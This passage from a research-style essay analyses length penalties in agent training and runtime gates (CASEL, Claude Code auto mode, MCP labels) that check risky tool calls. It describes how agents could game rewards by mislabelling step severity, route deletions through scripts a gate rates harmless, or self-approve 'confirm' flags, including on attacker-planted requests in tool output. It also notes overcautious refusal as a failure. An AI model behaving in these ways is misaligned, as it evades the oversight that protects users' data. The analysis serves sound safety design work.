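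Rewarding the check itself removes the need to wait for harm. The judge that Agarwal and colleagues used to compare trajectories can favor one for what the agent did along the way. Suppose two rollouts check before the deletion, two don't, and nothing goes wrong. A judge that always preferred checking and otherwise declared ties would give the careful rollouts 2.5 points each and the others 0.5. The length penalty for a 420-token deletion turn is only 0.05. Nobody has tested whether such a judge would detect a missing check in an ordinary task, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of the trajectories biased theirs. An agent could also learn to write checks that the judge rewards but that don't examine anything.

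### How agents could game the exemptions

If the agent supplies the consequence labels, it can reduce its own length penalty by rating every step as grave. Rating a file read at 0.95 instead of 0.05 cuts the penalty on 400 tokens from 0.038 to 0.002. In products where a high rating leads to an approval request, a length penalty instead favors rating every step as safe, and the labels become uninformative in both cases.

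Wang's agents received a reward that depended on their own statements. They learned to seek out situations they could predict perfectly, until their prediction accuracy approached 100% and their success on the tasks approached zero.

External labels remove that option but leave others. An agent could do its thinking wherever the penalty per token is lowest. Planning that adds a penalty of 0.025 before an edit would add 0.0025 in the reasoning block before a deletion, so the agent has an incentive to put off work until a grave step or to pad the block with repetition. The developer can limit this by discounting only the first few hundred tokens. The penalty for a 4,000-token block before the deletion would be 0.02 with an unlimited discount, but about 0.36 if the discount stopped after 400 tokens.

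A less obvious problem arises if the length penalty depends on the action the agent finally takes. Suppose the agent deliberates for 400 tokens about the deletion. If it goes ahead, the penalty for those tokens is 0.002. If it has doubts and lists the directory's contents instead, the penalty is 0.038, because that action is harmless. The agent is then penalized more for checking than for deleting. To avoid this, the developer could set the penalty rate before the agent starts reasoning, based on the most serious action available to it at that point. But an agent with permission to delete files could then reason at the lower rate at every step, and most of the saving in tokens would be lost.

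Agents can also respond to a penalty for harm by doing less, such as never deleting anything to avoid losing a directory. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can similarly make agents avoid tools altogether. In a mild case from the driving experiment, the model that followed the rules best made less progress along its route than it had before reinforcement learning. The reward therefore still has to include task success and count unnecessary refusals as failures.

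### Where the labels should come from

Labels that come from outside the agent don't change when its behavior does. Several methods in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* already get difficulty labels this way, from success rates. Consequence has no equally convenient measure, but its labels could come from people, from a separate model that stays fixed during training, or from descriptions of what each tool can change.

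Labeling a deletion as a file read does more harm than the reverse. If a file read is labeled as a deletion, the penalty on 50 tokens of unnecessary reasoning falls by about 0.005, and the agent may waste a little money. If a deletion is labeled as a file read, the penalty on its 400 tokens of deliberation is 0.038, which is more than the 0.015 they add to the expected reward when a failure loses one point. Training will then teach the agent to skip the deliberation.

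Such mistakes can be systematic. A rule that looks for deletion commands could rate a command as serious but rate a cleanup script that runs the same command as safe. The agent would then learn to deliberate before running the command but not before running the script, and training would not correct this unless the reward also counted the lost files.

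## The case for deciding scrutiny outside the trained model

When a training reward depends on labels for how serious an action's consequences are, the agent can learn bad habits from mistakes in those labels. A developer could instead apply the same length penalty regardless of the stakes and use the labels while the agent works. This requires a runtime gate, which is software outside the model that decides whether a proposed action runs immediately, is checked first or needs approval. If the gate stops dangerous deletions, it matters less that the agent has learned to treat deletions as routine.

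The length penalty doesn't act on the gate, so it can't push the gate towards brevity as it does the agent. A developer can also make the gate stricter without retraining anything, and a company can add a gate to a model it didn't train.

The break-even rule shows how much a gate could relieve the agent. Suppose the gate lets through a share γ of the failures that reach it. The agent's own deliberation then pays only when

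γ · (p0 − p1) · L > c

In the earlier example, deliberation prevented 1.5 failures per hundred for a length penalty of 0.03, so it was worthwhile whenever a failure lost more than 2. Behind a gate that stops 96% of failures, it is worthwhile only when a failure loses more than 50. But the formula uses the same catch rate for every kind of failure. Deliberation may mainly catch problems that aren't visible in the command, such as a directory that holds the only copy of something. A gate that reads only the command will miss those, and for them γ is close to 1.

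### How CASEL chooses a check

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a gate that examines each tool call before it runs. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability that the action is wrong. The gate adjusts a raw score using past cases, so that about 20% of the actions it rates at 20% do fail.
2. Estimate the consequence if the action is wrong, from 0 to 1.
3. Classify the action as read-only, reversible, compensable (a refund could make up for it, for example) or irreversible. The class limits the choice of checks. A sandbox, an isolated copy where the action can do no damage, suits reversible changes and tools that offer a trial run. Approval by a person is for compensable and irreversible actions.
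4. If the request is ambiguous, ask the user. If the agent's information is out of date, refresh it.
5. Otherwise, take whichever available option has the lowest cost.

With the weights that Zhang and colleagues use as their starting point, the cost of an option is

γ · p · s + 0.02 · k + 0.015 · q

Here p is the probability of failure, s is the consequence score, k is the computation the option uses, q is the burden on people and γ is the share of failures that remain. γ is 1 when the action runs directly, 0.42 with verification, 0.15 with a sandbox and 0.04 with approval. The table applies the formula to familiar steps, using invented probabilities and the consequence scores from the earlier discount example.

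| Step | p | s | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | – | – | Run directly |
| Edit a file | 20% | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.048 | – | Sandbox |
| Delete a directory | 20% | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.100 | – | 0.061 | Approval |
| Delete a directory | 2% | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.028 | – | 0.055 | Run directly |

A gate that used only uncertainty would treat the first three steps alike. The last row is less reassuring, because the gate lets a deletion run unchecked even though it goes wrong one time in fifty. The consequence score can't exceed 1, so losing the directory counts as only 19 times as bad as a failed file read. A developer who considers the loss much worse than that has to lower the weights on computation and burden, which makes the gate check more steps of every kind.

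The consequence score is the product of two numbers, capped at 1. The first is a fixed severity for each tool, based on metadata that a person can audit: whether the tool can change data, what privileges it has, how sensitive the data is and whether it moves money. The second reflects the size of the change, such as the number of records, the amount of money or the cost of undoing it. For example, if a deletion tool had a severity of 0.5, deleting one temporary file with a size factor of 0.1 would score 0.05, and deleting a directory of customer records with a size factor of 1.9 would score 0.95.

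The severity is fixed, so the agent can't game it by describing the action as harmless. The size factor is harder to get right because a deletion command contains the directory's name but not its contents, so something has to inspect the directory before the gate can score the command.

### What the simulation found

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate in a simulation with randomly generated actions and no language model. They used 20 random seeds, each with 120,000 test actions grouped into trajectories of 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A trajectory succeeded if no action failed, and it had a harmful side effect if an action with a consequence of at least 0.45 failed.

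All the rules in the table used the same amount of computation, slightly less than half the amount needed to verify every action.

| How the gate ranks actions | Checks available | Successful trajectories | Trajectories with harmful side effects | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Verification only | 47.8% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Consequence | Verification only | 45.1% | 15.5% | 0% |
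| Uncertainty | All | 48.8% | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | All | 43.5% | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | All | 46.3% | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's cost formula | All | 47.0% | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a running risk budget | All | 45.8% | 11.82% | 4.3% |

CASEL roughly halved harmful trajectories compared with ranking by uncertainty. Multiplying probability by consequence did slightly better but sent 45% more actions to a person for approval. Most of the improvement therefore comes from taking consequence into account, and CASEL's more elaborate formula mainly reduces the number of approvals needed.

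The first two rows matter most for length penalties. With verification as the only check, ranking by uncertainty produced more successes than ranking by consequence, but also more harm. A training reward based only on task success would favor the more harmful way of allocating checks. The same problem arises when an agent learns to deliberate over difficult steps but not over dangerous ones.

Verifying every action raised success to 58.8%, but 15.5% of trajectories still had harmful side effects, the same as when the gate verified only the actions that change something. The additional checks were all on read-only actions, which in this simulation could spoil a task but do no serious harm. An agent rewarded for success would have good reason to run those checks even though a company worried about lost records would not.

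The running risk budget performed worst of the rules that took consequence into account and had every check available. It added up the estimated risk of actions that ran without a check and forced a check once the total reached a limit. Late in a trajectory, this led to checks on low-risk actions just because earlier actions had used up the budget.

A budget shared across many agents can work better than a separate limit for each. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that all reacted to the same price alert. Each purchase was within its agent's limit, but together they left the company with 2.4 times the exposure it could tolerate. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times. A shared budget kept every run within the limit by refusing most of the purchases in the rush. But when the software counted each purchase at half its proper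 risk, 32% of runs went over the limit without any warning.

Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how well each check works, and their results depend heavily on those assumptions. Nearly all of CASEL's advantage comes from sandboxes and approvals, which they assumed stop 85% and 96% of failures. When they limited CASEL to verification, harmful trajectories rose to 15.5%. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL still did better than ranking by uncertainty (21.0% versus 24.3%) but lost most of its advantage.

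They also derive a statistical guarantee for the actions that run directly. With 40,000 calibration records, its safety margin was about 0.01 in average harm per action, and the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A disaster that scores 1 and happens once in a thousand actions adds only 0.001 to the average, so a developer would need roughly a hundred times as many records to certify that such disasters are rarer than that.

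### How well real checks work

Claude Code's auto mode provides some evidence about real checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate with three tiers. Tools that can't change anything run freely, as do file edits inside the project, which version control can usually reverse. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier first gives a one-token verdict on each action, then reasons only about the actions it flagged.

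The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning. Anthropic removes the reasoning so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier therefore gets the same evidence from an agent trained to reason briefly as from one that reasons at length, provided both make the same calls.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 96% in the CASEL simulation. If approval stopped only 13.6% of failures, asking before the riskier deletion in the cost table would score 0.218, worse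 than running it unchecked.

The classifier does less well at catching mistakes that agents make by being overeager. Anthropic collected 52 real cases, and auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it caused few interruptions.

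### Effort levels as a coarser control

Users and products already have one way to control deliberation from outside the model, which is to set the effort level. They usually set it once for the whole task, so in the directory task, high effort allows more reasoning before both the file listing and the deletion. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the change also applied to harmless and dangerous steps alike. Sun and colleagues found that the highest level could cost 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level.

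They also tried letting the models pick their own effort level from the task description, but this was not consistently better than choosing at random. It worked better to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest if an external check found that the first attempt failed. For every model and benchmark, this matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest level, often at lower cost. On command-line tasks, Kimi K3's success rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%.

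Checking a low-effort run afterward and retrying at high effort works only if the first attempt does no lasting damage. If the first run deletes the only copy of the records, the second can't restore them. Preventing that loss requires a gate that acts before the deletion.

*Ares* (2026) makes the control finer by choosing an effort level for each step. A small separate model, the router, reads the history and the latest observation, writes a short rationale and picks the level for the next action. A developer could train a router like this to choose high effort before dangerous actions, but would need examples labeled by the consequences of the actions.

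More effort doesn't guarantee that the agent thinks about harm. According to Zeng and colleagues, agents at higher effort can devote more of their reasoning to retrieving information, verifying and recovering from errors. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini by asking it to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model rightly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, but that difference could be chance. Changing the prompt helped more than raising the effort.

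*SEAM* (2026) found something similar in agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where the hazard was visible only on the screen. Reasoning reduced harmful actions but left many. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction cut the rate of harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% for the general-purpose models, but had little effect on two specialized computer-use agents. For many models, a gate might therefore prevent more harm by adding a warning about the specific hazard than by requiring more reasoning.

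### Harm that the metadata does not show

A gate can account for consequences only if it has information about them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which tools can be labeled read-only or destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 of these tools and found that only 3.1% were labeled destructive and 26.0% had no labels. MCP treats an unlabeled tool as destructive, which is safe but gives a gate no information about how bad a failure would be.

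Errors like these are costly. When Zhang and colleagues halved every consequence estimate in their simulation, CASEL's harmful trajectories rose from 7.0% to 18.8%.

Even accurate labels on a tool don't describe what a particular call will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Checking that a command is well formed doesn't help much either. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) confirms, for instance, that a program exists and accepts the options the agent gave it, but a correctly written command to delete the wrong directory would pass both checks.

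Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a gate that examines only the final call has no basis for blocking it.

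One monitor records which data went into which file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions cut unsafe outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A gate that keeps a record of what happened before can therefore catch harm that isn't visible in the call itself.

The directory task is harder, because the missing fact may not be in the record. Auto mode's classifier would receive the user's request to remove the old directory and the agent's attempt to do so, but not the contents of files the agent has read, so it would miss that another program still uses the directory. Anthropic has since begun giving the classifier the state of the project before commands that could discard unsaved work. Each such addition covers one kind of danger, which someone has to anticipate. An agent that deliberates can in principle look for dangers nobody anticipated, which is a reason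 to preserve some of its own checking even when a good external check is in place.

### What approvals ask of people

CASEL sent 8.7% of actions for approval, or 1.7 per 20-step trajectory, while the simpler product rule sent 2.5 per trajectory. Even a few requests take effort to answer well. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. With a display that traced the consequences of each action, they approved 24.2% and took 33 seconds, and they reported a much heavier workload. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Much of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%.

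People also get worse at reviewing commands as the prompts add up. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, though most of those are probably harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when time was short. An agent under a length penalty and its user can both end up skipping checks, because each has learned that checking rarely changes anything.

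Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files it examined. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A person can read five requests a day carefully but will start to approve them by reflex at five hundred, so reviewers may catch fewer problems when they are asked for approval more often.

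In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired destructive MCP tools with 25 popular applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. They estimate that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before using any tool not labeled as safe. But among harmless tools that looked risky, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Better labels would reduce the burden of these unnecessary prompts more than asking people to concentrate harder.

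### When the agent has to trigger the gate

A gate protects against careless habits only if the agent can't skip it. Some tools take confirmation from a setting that the agent fills in itself. Yao and colleagues tested one with a request to delete a note, and the model set "confirm" to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user. This was harmless because the user had requested the deletion. But four of the five models they tested also carried out deletion requests that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, often setting "confirm" to true themselves.

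Asking the user adds tokens, so a length penalty would make this worse, just as it can lower an agent's own risk ratings. Rewards that penalize tool calls could have the same effect. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to make fewer calls, classifies rechecking a confirmed result as redundant. That is usually correct, but an agent trained this way could learn to treat an optional safety check as another call to avoid.

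*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) provides some evidence against this case. It gave agents that manage electricity grids a safety checker, which was optional in one condition and compulsory in the other. The agents used it even when they didn't have to, and making it compulsory changed little. Nearly all their violations came from actions that the checker had wrongly passed. For those agents, a better checker would have helped more than a stricter rule. But the experiment didn't train them under a length penalty, so it can't show whether they would have kept using the checker if each use had lowered their reward.

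The safer design is for the program that runs the agent to intercept every call, as auto mode does. Most programs don't do this by default. Yao and colleagues found no approval step in the standard setup of 32 of the 41 open-source programs and developer kits they examined.

Even a compulsory gate can affect what the agent learns if it is in place during training. Each refusal lengthens the trajectory, so a length penalty rewards the agent for finding actions that the gate allows, whether or not they are safer. For example, the agent might learn to delete directories through a cleanup script that the gate rates as harmless instead of deleting them directly. A developer could weaken this incentive by exempting the tokens that follow a refusal from the length penalty, or remove it by training the agent without the gate and adding the gate only at deployment.
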